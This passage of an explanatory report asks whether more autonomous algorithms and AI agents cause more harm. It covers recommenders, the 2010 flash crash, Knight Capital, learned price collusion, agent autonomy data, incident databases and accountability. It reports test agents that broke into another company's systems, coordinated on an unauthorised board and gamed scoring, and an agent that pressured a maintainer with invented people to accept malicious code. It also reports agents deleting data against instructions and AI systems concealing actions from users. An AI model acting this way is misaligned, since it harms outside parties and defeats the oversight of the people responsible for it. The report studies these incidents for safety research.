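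Researchers would also need to measure everyone's tastes in the same way. They could occasionally show all three groups the same random selection of items, and ask people whether they were satisfied with their use of the service and with how their interests had changed. At the end, they would move everyone to the same recommender. Differences between the groups that remained months later would be evidence of lasting change rather than a reaction to the current feed.

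The long-horizon group would probably spend more time on the service, and the extra time could affect people even if the content were the same. Comparing users who happened to spend equal time would introduce a new bias, since the recommender influences who stays. It would be better to repeat the comparison with a daily time limit for both groups.

The effects may be small. Researchers would need about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level. That is feasible for a large platform, and the samples in the Meta study were big enough.

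Outsiders can't set the value of *γ* on YouTube or Instagram. The European Union's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers access platforms' data, but not assign users to different algorithms. Researchers could run a smaller experiment with a browser extension that reorders posts using either a short-sighted or a long-horizon model. Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders publish their own feeds, would give them more control. In either case, they would have to recruit thousands of people to take part for months, collect enough data to train the models, and persuade an ethics board to approve a system that might learn to manipulate its participants.

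A platform could run such a study far more cheaply. In 2019, YouTube already had short-sighted and long-horizon recommenders running on real users. It would only have needed to add the surveys and the random selections, keep its experiment going for longer and publish the results.

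## What do trading and pricing algorithms show?

Harm in a market usually appears as a recorded price or loss, which makes it easier to measure than harm from a recommender, which involves people's tastes. Market programs also differ widely in agency. Two of the best-known sudden failures came from programs that followed fixed rules, while other programs have learned by trial and error to keep prices high.

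### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points, briefly wiping out $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), examined the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). MarketWatch published an edited version of their summary as *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

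Prices were already falling that day on news of the European debt crisis, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, futures contracts that track the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The program's only target was to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time".

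High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell very fast and keep few holdings for long, were probably among the first buyers. They soon began to sell, and with few other buyers left, they passed contracts back and forth among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program's sales target for the next minute is 900. If traders pass the same contracts around until the volume reaches 50,000, the target rises to 4,500, even with no new buyers.

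The E-Mini lost more than 5% in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed.

Individual shares were still in trouble. Many firms' trading systems had paused automatically so that staff could assess the situation. Some firms then left the market, while others went back to trading by hand and couldn't keep up with the volume. There were so few buyers that some shares sold for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. Putting people back in charge, usually a safeguard, contributed to the shortage of buyers because so many firms did it at once.

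The selling program was also only part of the cause. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. it sold about 35,000 contracts, less than half of the net sales by investors like the fund company in those minutes. The program did much less damage once buyers had returned. After the pause, it sold the remaining 40,000 or so contracts in about six minutes while prices were rising rapidly.

The company's earlier sale of as many contracts took more than five hours. Its staff entered some of the orders by hand and used programs that took account of price and time as well as volume. The program used in May took account of less, which suggests that a more sophisticated selling program might have done less harm. The comparison is loose, though, since people did part of the work in the earlier sale and market conditions may have been different. According to the New York Times article quoted in *Flash Crash report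 released* (2010), a bank supplied the May program but the fund company chose its settings.

### Knight Capital's old code

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 through about 45 minutes of unintended trading. The regulator's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013), traces the loss to software that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier.

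Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent these to the exchanges. An old function in the router, called Power Peg, used to count the shares it had traded and stop when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the code without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the switch for an old function called Power Peg. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked. When the market opened on 1 August, orders that used the switch activated Power Peg on that server. Power Peg no longer had a working counter to track how many shares had been bought or sold, so it kept sending orders to the market after customers' orders had been filled.

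The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it didn't own. Its trading also moved prices. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%.

People had several chances to stop this. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error, but nobody had set these up as alerts or acted on them. Senior staff saw a huge position building in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could block orders. Technicians then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those as well.

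Knight's staff could in principle have disconnected the router at any time. The SEC found that they had no clear guidance on when to do so, and they searched for the fault while the router kept sending orders. Knight lost about $10 million per minute of trading, so even a quick diagnosis would have been expensive.

### Why a seller might not undercut its rival

Neither of these programs learned anything. Pricing software that does learn may cause harm more slowly, by overcharging customers for years without anyone noticing.

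Competing sellers normally have a reason to undercut each other. Suppose two shops each earn 10 a day at a high price. If one cuts its price, it takes customers from the other and earns 15 that day. But if the other responds with a price war, both may earn only 5 a day for the next two days before prices recover. The shop that cut its price would then have gained 5 on the first day and lost 5 on each of the next two.

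Whether cutting the price is worthwhile depends on the seller's discount factor *γ*. At 0.95, the later losses count for 9.3, so keeping the price high is better. At 0.35, they count for only 2.4, so cutting is better. If both sellers look far enough ahead and expect a cut to start a price war, they can keep prices high without communicating. Economists call this *tacit collusion*.

Can software discover this by itself? Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested it with a simple form of reinforcement learning called Q-learning. The program keeps a table with an entry for every action it could take in every situation. Each entry estimates the total profit that will follow, with later profits discounted by *γ*. After each action, the program updates one entry:

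new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit just earned + *γ* × best estimate in the new situation)

The learning rate *α* sets how much the latest experience changes the estimate. If the old estimate is 10, the profit is 1, the best estimate in the new situation is 12, *α* is 0.15 and *γ* is 0.95, then the new estimate is 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × (1 + 11.4), or 10.36. The program mostly picks the action with the highest estimate, but it also tries random actions, often at first and hardly ever later.

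In the main experiment, two such programs sold competing products in a simulated market. Each could choose among 15 prices, from just below the competitive level to just above the monopoly level (the price that would maximise the two firms' joint profit). Each stored only the previous period's prices, so its table had 15 × 15 × 15, or 3,375, entries. The programs could not communicate and began with no information about the market.

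### How high the prices went

Calvano and colleagues measured how far profits rose from the competitive level (0%) towards the monopoly level (100%). Across a wide range of settings for learning and random trials, average profits rose 70% to 90% of the way. The table gives results for one representative choice of those settings.

| Simulated market | Distance from competitive to monopoly profit |
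|---|---|
| Two sellers, *γ* = 0.95 | 85% |
| Two sellers, demand varies at random | 70% to 80% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | Below 60% |
| Two sellers, *γ* = 0.35 | 16% |

High prices alone don't prove collusion, since the programs might not have learned that a price cut would be profitable. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program then cut its price too. For example, it went from 1.78 to about 1.54, whatever the size of the first cut. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the first program's total profit by 3% to 4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

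The last row of the table matters most for the link between agency and harm. Researchers have found it hard to isolate the planning horizon in recommenders, but here they could vary it through *γ* without changing the market, the objective or the method. As *γ* fell from 0.95 to 0.35, most of the extra profit disappeared. The real effect may be stronger than measured, because rounding to the nearest available price could by itself produce a score of about 12%. Programs with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish a price cut, also priced almost competitively.

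However, *γ* also affects how quickly new experience replaces old. The extra profit rose slightly again when *γ* fell below 0.35, which the theory of collusion doesn't predict. Calvano and colleagues suspect that worse learning caused this.

Other simulations also suggest that poor learning, as well as long-term planning, can lead to high prices. Calvano and colleagues discuss an earlier study by Waltman and Kaymak in which programs without foresight or memory held back output, and so raised prices, even more than far-sighted ones did. They also cite work on pricing systems that ignore competitors and so underestimate how many customers they would gain by charging less. Calvano and colleagues expect firms to drop software that makes such mistakes, but a firm may not notice a mistake that raises its profits.

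### How far the simulation carries over

The programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle, which would take years if each period lasted a few minutes. Prices began to rise well before that, and firms could train their software in advance. But training against one rival prepares a program poorly for another. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the score fell from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time, though not quite to the old level.

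Slow learning would be less of an obstacle in financial markets, where millions of trades can take place within days or even hours. But Calvano and colleagues warn that their model doesn't describe such markets, where individual firms also tend to have less power over prices.

The simulated sellers were also unusually alike because they all used the same learning method. Real competitors may use different software, and their costs change in ways that rivals can't see. A rival might then cut its price because its supplies got cheaper rather than to win customers, and software that can't distinguish between the two may be less able to keep prices high.

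### German petrol stations

Petrol stations in Germany must disclose their prices, so a competitor's software can follow every change. Assad, Clark and colleagues used these prices in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024) to study what happened after pricing software became widely available there in 2017.

The stations don't disclose whether they use such software, so the researchers had to infer it. Clark and Ershov (2023), in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, explain that the team looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price and in how it reacted to competitors, the oil price and the weather. The team counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed within four weeks. About a fifth of stations qualified, and most of the changes occurred in the summer of 2017.

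Stations that adopt the software may differ from the others, for example by expecting better business. To account for this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from how many other stations of its brand had adopted. This works only if the brand's decision has no other effect on the station's margin (its price minus its costs).

"Algorithmic Pricing and Competition", a study of German petrol stations, found that adopting pricing software raised margins by about 15%. Stations without a nearby competitor had no increase, which suggests that the software weakened competition rather than, for example, improving forecasts of demand. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and then by almost 40%. An earlier working paper by Assad and colleagues gave lower figures, 9% overall and 28% where both stations in a two-station market adopted, so the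 pattern seems more certain than the exact size of the increase.

These increases are in the margin, not the price. If a station earns 8 cents a litre, a 40% rise in its margin adds 3.2 cents to the price of each litre, and a driver who buys 1,000 litres a year pays €32 more. Across many drivers, this adds up to a systemic harm.

Where all the stations had adopted pricing software, each became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow an increase. This resembles the punishment in the simulation, though one line of code that matches any lower price nearby could produce the same behaviour. A competitor that expects an instant match has little to gain from cutting its price. The German results are therefore good evidence that pricing software can raise margins, but weaker evidence that the software had to learn or plan to do so.

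Clark and Ershov add that, according to the software's developers, most adopters let it run without human intervention. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence that any petrol brand or software company behaved anticompetitively.

### Software that recommends a rent

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords in the United States. Clark and Ershov report that tenants and others brought more than 20 lawsuits against it in 2022 and 2023, claiming that landlords used the software to coordinate on higher rents. A similar suit accused hotel operators in Las Vegas of using another company's software in the same way.

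The suits describe what economists call a *hub and spoke* arrangement, in which competitors don't talk to each other but all deal with the same company. If that company draws on data from all of them, it can help them avoid competing. Its software doesn't need to learn to punish price cuts, because it advises several of the competitors at once.

Landlords could refuse the rents that RealPage recommended, so the alleged harm didn't require high directness of impact. But human review does little for people whose interests the reviewer doesn't share. A caseworker who reviews a wrongly calculated debt may protect the person who would have to pay it, whereas a landlord has little reason to object to a recommended rent that is too high, because he will receive it as long as someone will still rent the flat.

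### The cases compared

The scores in this table are judgments based on Chan and colleagues' definitions. Several of the scores for the commercial pricing software are uncertain because the accounts of it don't give enough information to settle them.

| Case | Underspecification | Directness of impact | Goal-directedness | Long-term planning | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling program, 2010 | Low | High | High for volume, none for price | Low | Helped to trigger a market crash |
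| Knight's router, 2012 | Low | High | Low: it kept trading after it had filled the orders | Low | Over $460 million lost |
| Simulated sellers, *γ* = 0.95 | High | High, but only in a simulation | High | High | Profits 85% of the way to monopoly |
| Simulated sellers, *γ* = 0.35 | High | High, but only in a simulation | High | Low | Profits 16% of the way to monopoly |
| German petrol software | Probably high | High where nobody intervenes | Probably high | Unknown | Margins up about 15% |
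| RealPage's software | Unknown | Limited: landlords could refuse | Unknown | Unknown | Higher rents, according to the lawsuits |

Directness is the only dimension on which both programs behind the sudden failures score high, as it was for the benefit systems in Michigan and Australia. More agency on the other dimensions might have helped. For example, a router that pursued the goal of filling each order would have stopped when the order was full.

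The size of the losses also depended on the speed of Knight's router and its access to billions of dollars' worth of trades, and neither speed nor access to money is among the four dimensions. A router that sent one unwanted order a minute would have had an equally direct impact, but it would have sent only about 45 of them before someone stopped it.

The simulated sellers give the clearest support for a link between planning and harm, because only the planning horizon changed between the two rows. They also learned to punish price cuts without being told to. The petrol stations show that similar harm can occur in a real market, but not which dimension of agency produced it. If the claims against RealPage are right, shared information can lead to such harm even without foresight or direct control.

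### Pauses, limits and tests

Regulators responded to the sudden failures with measures that paused trading or blocked orders. After the flash crash, the SEC approved a trial of automatic pauses that halted trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five. It also adopted a rule requiring brokers to block orders that were clearly wrong or exceeded preset limits. Knight broke this rule, which was already in force when its router failed. The firm paid $12 million to settle the first case under the rule, according to the SEC (2013), far less than it had lost in the market.

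Pauses and limits don't help against prices that are too high every day. Competition law is also hard to apply to them, because in most countries it targets agreements between firms, and programs that learn to keep prices high may never make one. A British government panel said in 2019 that the legal approach might have to change if more evidence emerged of algorithms coordinating by themselves. Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, had asked for more evidence in 2018, and the study of petrol stations has since provided some.

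Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could test pricing software in simulated markets and flag any program that responds to a competitor's price cut in a way that keeps prices high. Calvano and colleagues also see this as an advantage of software over human sellers, whose intentions can't be tested this way. But their own experiment shows that a program that has learned to keep prices high with one competitor may price almost competitively when it first meets another, so a short test against an unfamiliar opponent could wrongly clear it. The authority would have to let the program keep learning during the test, preferably against the software its real competitors use.

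## Do AI agents now in use cause more harm when given more autonomy?

Nobody can say yet, because the companies that know how often agents run haven't measured the harm, and the researchers who collect cases of harm don't know how many runs caused no harm. Comparing rates of harm would require counts of both runs and harms, for agents with more autonomy and for agents with less.

### How Anthropic scored autonomy and risk

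Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the first kind of data, drawn from two samples from late 2025 and early 2026. One is 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running code or sending a message), picked at random from the traffic of customers who build their own software on Anthropic's models. Anthropic could see the context of each call but couldn't join the calls into whole runs. The other sample comes from Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow sessions from start to finish.

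Claude itself rated the tool calls from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 meant a mistake would have no consequences, and a 10 meant the action could do substantial harm. The autonomy score was low if the agent seemed to be following explicit instructions and high if it was operating independently, so the scale mixes underspecification with directness of impact. Anthropic then grouped similar actions and averaged their scores.

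| Group of actions | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Planting hidden code that steals access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Installing bug fixes on live websites | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Checking that a system is still running | 1.1 | 8.0 |

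Most actions were low-risk, while autonomy varied widely. Few groups scored high on both risk and autonomy, and Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest groups were security tests rather than real attacks. It published a chart of the two scores but no correlation between them. Readers can't calculate one from the table because it contains only groups from the extremes.

Even a strong correlation would mainly reflect what people choose to delegate. The risk score estimates how bad a mistake could be, but Anthropic didn't observe whether anything went wrong. For instance, it couldn't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades were real. The scores are also one model's judgments about one company's customers, and privacy rules kept staff from checking the underlying data by hand.

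About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% seemed to involve a person in some way. The true share with a person involved is probably lower, because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of the calls looked irreversible, but in this sample that is still about 8,000 actions.

### Longer runs and fewer approvals

Anthropic tracked how much freedom people give Claude Code by measuring how long it worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds and hardly changed. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one run in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth across new model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause.

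Users also let Claude act without any manual approval more often as they gained experience, from roughly 20% of sessions among those with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% among those with about 750. But experienced users interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks they had switched from approving each action to watching and stepping in.

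Interrupting an agent when necessary could be an improvement on approving its actions in advance, since approval easily becomes a habit, but the interruption has to arrive in time. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that deleted a company's live database and its backups in roughly nine seconds. In another case in the paper, a woman watched an agent delete her e-mails and repeatedly used her phone to tell it to stop. It had irreversibly deleted more than 200 by the time she reached her computer and shut it down.

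Anthropic's closest comparison of autonomy with results uses data on its own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But the models also improved over those months, and a session can succeed at its task while damaging something else.

### Autonomy is not handed out at random

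People who know what they are doing tend to give an agent more freedom. In a follow-up, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Claude rated users' expertise in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. An expert's instruction typically led to 12 actions, and a novice's to about five. Novices' sessions met the strictest measure of success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher.

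This could hide a real danger. Suppose that removing approvals doubles the share of sessions that do damage, for experts and novices alike:

| User | Damage with approvals | Damage without approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 2% | 4% |
| Novice | 10% | 20% |

If experts account for 80% of sessions without approvals and 20% of sessions with approvals, damage occurs in 7.2% of the unapproved sessions and 8.4% of the approved ones. Comparing only these totals would suggest that autonomy makes agents safer.

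The bias can also make autonomy look more harmful than it is. In the customers' traffic, a person was involved in 87% of the calls for the simplest tasks but 67% of those for the most complex. Less supervised agents were therefore doing harder work, which would probably fail more often under any level of supervision.

### What the incident databases say

Two databases sort incidents by autonomy. Wang and colleagues gathered 695 cases from public repositories. They coded 453 as low in autonomy, meaning the user took part in each contribution, and 242 as high, meaning the agent took the lead. They sorted the failures into 12 types, all of which occurred at both levels. The table shows five of these types, and one incident can count under several.

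| Type of failure | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Someone sees the problem but has no chance to stop it | 6 | 54 |
| Permission given for one purpose spreads to others | 16 | 28 |
| Nobody can undo or properly correct the result | 22 | 20 |
| The agent does more than the user asked | 170 | 91 |
| The user comes to depend on the agent | 49 | 5 |

The first row has the widest gap in that direction, but this is almost true by definition, because an agent that acts between check-ins leaves its user less time to react. Wang and colleagues draw no inference from the sizes of these counts, but they argue that lowering an agent's autonomy changes the form of a failure "rather than whether it produces one". Their data can't support that claim, because a collection of failures doesn't include those that closer supervision prevented.

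The worst outcomes occurred at both low and high autonomy. Wang and colleagues describe three deaths that followed conversations with chatbots, and they coded all three cases as low autonomy. They also describe a Tesla driver who died after months of relying on the car's automation, a case they coded as high autonomy.

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, come closer to relating autonomy to severity. They catalogued 487 events and recorded whether each had hurt someone or only shown that harm was possible. In 336 of them, a generative AI system had itself taken the action. Among these, 8% of the events involving simple assistants had hurt someone, compared with 54% of those involving fully autonomous systems.

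Most of that gap comes from how the events became public. Researchers who find a weakness usually report it before anyone gets hurt, and such reports make up nearly all the records on assistants. The last column below excludes these reports, leaving only real attacks and failures that involved no attacker.

| Autonomy | Records | Real harm | Share from research or reported weaknesses | Real harm in the remaining records |
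|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 8% | 92% | 6 of 7 |
| Needs approval | 25 | 8% | 92% | 2 of 2 |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 24% | 69% | 40 of 52 |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 54% | 44% | 30 of 33 |

When Kumar and colleagues gave every level of autonomy in the full catalogue the same mix of sources, the shares became 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, with no clear trend. This adjustment may hide a real effect, because if autonomous agents do more damage in use, more of their records will come from real events, and evening out the mix will erase that difference. Some of the groups also contain only one or two records. Kumar and colleagues conclude that they can't identify an effect of autonomy in either direction from their catalogue. Their employer sells security products for agents, so they had no commercial reason to play down such an effect.

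METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. It grades them by how far the agent overstepped and how much it concealed, and found elements of both in 25 cases. It doesn't grade how much autonomy the agents had.

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) examines more than 183,000 transcripts that people had posted on X. It identifies 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 in which an AI system appeared to work against its user's wishes, hide something, or both. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, while posts discussing the subject rose only 1.7-fold, so growing interest alone probably doesn't explain the increase. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins notes that the increase coincided with the launch of more agentic models. However, use also surged, with the number of Claude Code users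 doubling between January and mid-February 2026, according to Anthropic. The number of incidents could therefore have risen even if each session was as safe as before.

### The tests of July 2026

The most widely reported incidents of 2026 happened during tests of how well agents could attack computer systems.

In the largest case, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research was one of three outside investigators who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents were meant to work separately but communicated through a message board that nobody had authorised. Within four hours they found a general way to cheat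 on the test, then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept it. Axios reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages. The consultancy Thoughtworks says that about 700 agents took part in the attack, that the task was impossible, and that some safeguards were switched off or didn't work. These figures describe the agents' activity and give little indication of how much damage Hugging Face suffered.

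The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar problem on 28 July. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge by seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases the outcome depended on somebody's vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

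Anthropic had also recently reported incidents. AISI sees these, along with OpenAI's and its own, as signs that capable agents in research settings may cause harm by exceeding their authorisation, even when nobody is misusing them.

The scores below are judgments based on Chan and colleagues' definitions.

| Case | Underspecification | Directness of impact | Goal-directedness | Long-term planning |
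|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | High: the agents found their own route | High once they reached real systems | High, for the test score | High for the group, which worked together for days |
| AISI's ten runs | High | High | High: they kept looking for a way through | High in the longest sequence, unclear in the others |

Nearly every known score in these cases is high, so they can't show which dimension mattered most. The nine-second deletion is a useful contrast because it was highly direct and did serious damage without a long plan.

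The testers also misjudged how directly their agents could affect the world. OpenAI had put its agents in separate sandboxes, yet they reached another company's systems. AISI had given its agents internet access so they could download tools, and didn't expect them to use it on real people. Operators may therefore describe an agent's autonomy incorrectly, which is a problem for any study that relies on their descriptions.

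### Why these incidents don't establish a trend

All the July cases came from tests, and AISI says that its test conditions do not reflect how companies release these models to the public. It had switched off the developers' filters for dangerous requests. It had also misconfigured some tasks, so that the agents wrongly believed they couldn't succeed within the rules. The misconfiguration doesn't explain every case, because some agents overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed. AISI can't yet say how likely the same behaviour is outside its tests.

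Unusually, AISI published the number of uneventful runs. Agents overstepped in 8% of the 122 runs, but that figure is hard to generalise because the runs weren't independent. One agent left behind accounts and materials that later agents found and used. Every agent also had open internet access, so there was no less autonomous group for comparison.

The same incidents can support opposite conclusions when the number of uneventful runs is unknown. Wang and colleagues' collection contains about half as many high-autonomy incidents as low-autonomy ones. If people used both kinds of agent equally often, each use of a more autonomous agent would be about half as likely to appear in the collection as each use of a less autonomous one. If they used less autonomous agents ten times as often, it would be about five times as likely.

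The number of incidents also depends on what counts as one incident. The attack on Hugging Face could be counted as one incident or as 700, one for each agent that took part. Kumar and colleagues' rules would count it as one record, with the same weight as an agent deleting a single database.

Incident dates can also be misleading, because an incident may come to light long after it happened. AISI is now auditing its past tests for similar behaviour it may have missed. If it finds any, the number of known incidents will rise without any agent having become more dangerous.

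### Data that would settle the question

A useful record would cover every run, including uneventful ones, and list the model, the task, the user's experience, the agent's permissions, and the points at which a person could intervene. Someone other than the operator would need to check for damage, including damage that appeared weeks later or affected people who had never used the agent. Existing catalogues fall far short of this standard. For 390 of the 487 records in Kumar and colleagues' registry, the sources don't include how the safeguards performed, and there is too little information on whether the damage was reversible to analyse reversibility.

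Even with better records, it would be hard to isolate the effect of autonomy because experts and novices choose different settings. A company could solve this problem by randomly assigning willing users either to approve every action or to let the agent run on its own, with the same model and the same kinds of task. It would then count lost files, reversed changes, unwanted purchases and complaints from outsiders.

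If serious damage occurred in one session in 10,000 with approvals and two in 10,000 without, such a trial would need about 235,000 sessions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It would need more if the same users contributed many sessions. A total of about 470,000 sessions is a lot for a university, but not much more than the 400,000 Anthropic has already analysed.

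No company could ethically run a trial that risked attacks on real organisations. Researchers could instead repeat a test like AISI's in a sealed copy of the internet, varying one condition at a time: whether a person approves outside contacts, whether the task is solvable, and whether the filters are on. Companies could also reveal how often similar behaviour occurs in training. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to have that information and be able to run the models themselves to reproduce what happened.

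An agent might still recognise a sealed copy as a test. AISI isn't sure what its agents believed, even though the people they contacted were real.

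## Who answers for the harm when a system acts on its own?

Someone can answer in three ways for the damage an agent does. They can deserve *blame*, a moral judgment that they did wrong. They can face *legal liability*, which means a court can punish them or make them pay. They can have a *duty to explain* to the people affected what happened and why.

Legal liability, moral blame and a public explanation can each be missing when the others are present. A manufacturer may have to pay for a defective product even though none of its staff did anything wrong. An engineer may deserve blame for carelessness that no law covers. A government can settle a lawsuit without explaining who made the decision.

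### Four barriers that don't depend on agency

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four reasons people often fail to answer for harm done by software. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, some of them fatal. Faulty software, missing hardware safeguards and a poor response to early complaints all contributed, so no single person had clearly caused the deaths.

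Nissenbaum returned to the subject with Cooper, Moss and Laufer in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022). They argue that machine learning raises all four barriers to accountability.

| Barrier | Ordinary software | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Many hands | Programmers, managers and suppliers each contribute a part | Other people also supply the data, the tools and the models |
| Bugs | People accept faults as inevitable and blame nobody for them | Developers can treat a harmful output as normal statistical error |
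| The computer as scapegoat | Staff say that the computer did it | People speak as if the system had made a moral choice |
| Ownership without liability | The maker keeps the profits but disclaims the damage | The maker can also keep the model and its data secret |

Chan and colleagues cite both works but distinguish agency from bugs. An agent may cause harm in a way nobody foresaw, even though its code contains no fault that a programmer could identify and fix. This could be a fifth barrier.

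### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias made the best-known argument for a gap in responsibility in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He holds that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it. A machine that learns from experience may follow rules that its maker never wrote and can't foresee. Matthias concludes that nobody is responsible in such cases, because it would be unfair to blame the maker and senseless to blame the machine.

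In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich argues that a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon can still have enough control to be responsible for what it does, because she chooses whether to send it, though she doesn't choose each target. Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He argues that holding someone responsible is a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology, so a machine's unpredictability doesn't create a gap in responsibility.

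Much of this disagreement is about how precisely a maker must foresee the harm. A company that gives an agent internet access and few safeguards can predict that the agent may break into a website, even if it can't predict which one. In negligence law, usually only the general kind of harm must be foreseeable. By this standard, a gap in responsibility remains only when nobody had reason to expect that kind of harm, and each published incident makes that harder to claim.

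Himmelreich's argument works less well for people further from the decision. The commander knows that she is deploying a weapon and has considerable control over the harm it causes. Someone who labelled training images for the weapon also helped to cause that harm, but had little control over it and may not even know what the images were for.

### Where the blame lands

Blame sometimes falls on a person who had too little control over what happened. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the human operator nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame and protect the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and left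 confused pilots to fly the plane.

In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the operator behind the wheel wasn't watching the road. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, but charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had failed to do her job, but people are bad at supervising a machine that usually works.

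Experiments give mixed evidence on how autonomy affects blame. Kim and Hinds (2006) found in *Who Should I Blame?* that people who worked with a more autonomous robot gave it more of the credit and blame, and gave less to themselves and other participants.

*Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) examines how people assign blame for crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car. When only one of them had made a mistake, people blamed that one more, but when both had, they blamed the human more. This supports Elish's observation, since in many real crashes the machine makes an error and the human fails to correct it.

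Kim and Hinds varied the robot's autonomy in their experiment, while Awad and colleagues varied who had made a mistake. Neither experiment shows that people would excuse the company. In a survey by Sullivan and Fosso Wamba, cited by Chan and colleagues, respondents didn't usually see fictional AI robots as moral agents and tended to hold the developers responsible. An experiment would not detect this if it let people blame only the robot or the person next to it.

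### Does the word "agent" excuse the maker?

Some critics call AI agency a myth that hides the people who design, train and profit from these systems. A company could exploit the idea by saying its agent "decided" to do something, as if no employee had been involved.

Chan and colleagues agree that people remain responsible, but they defend using the word "agency" for software. They argue that if we assume software can't have agency, we won't notice when we are handing over our own. They also want us to look at the economic incentives and company culture behind a developer's choices, since blaming individuals would leave these unchanged.

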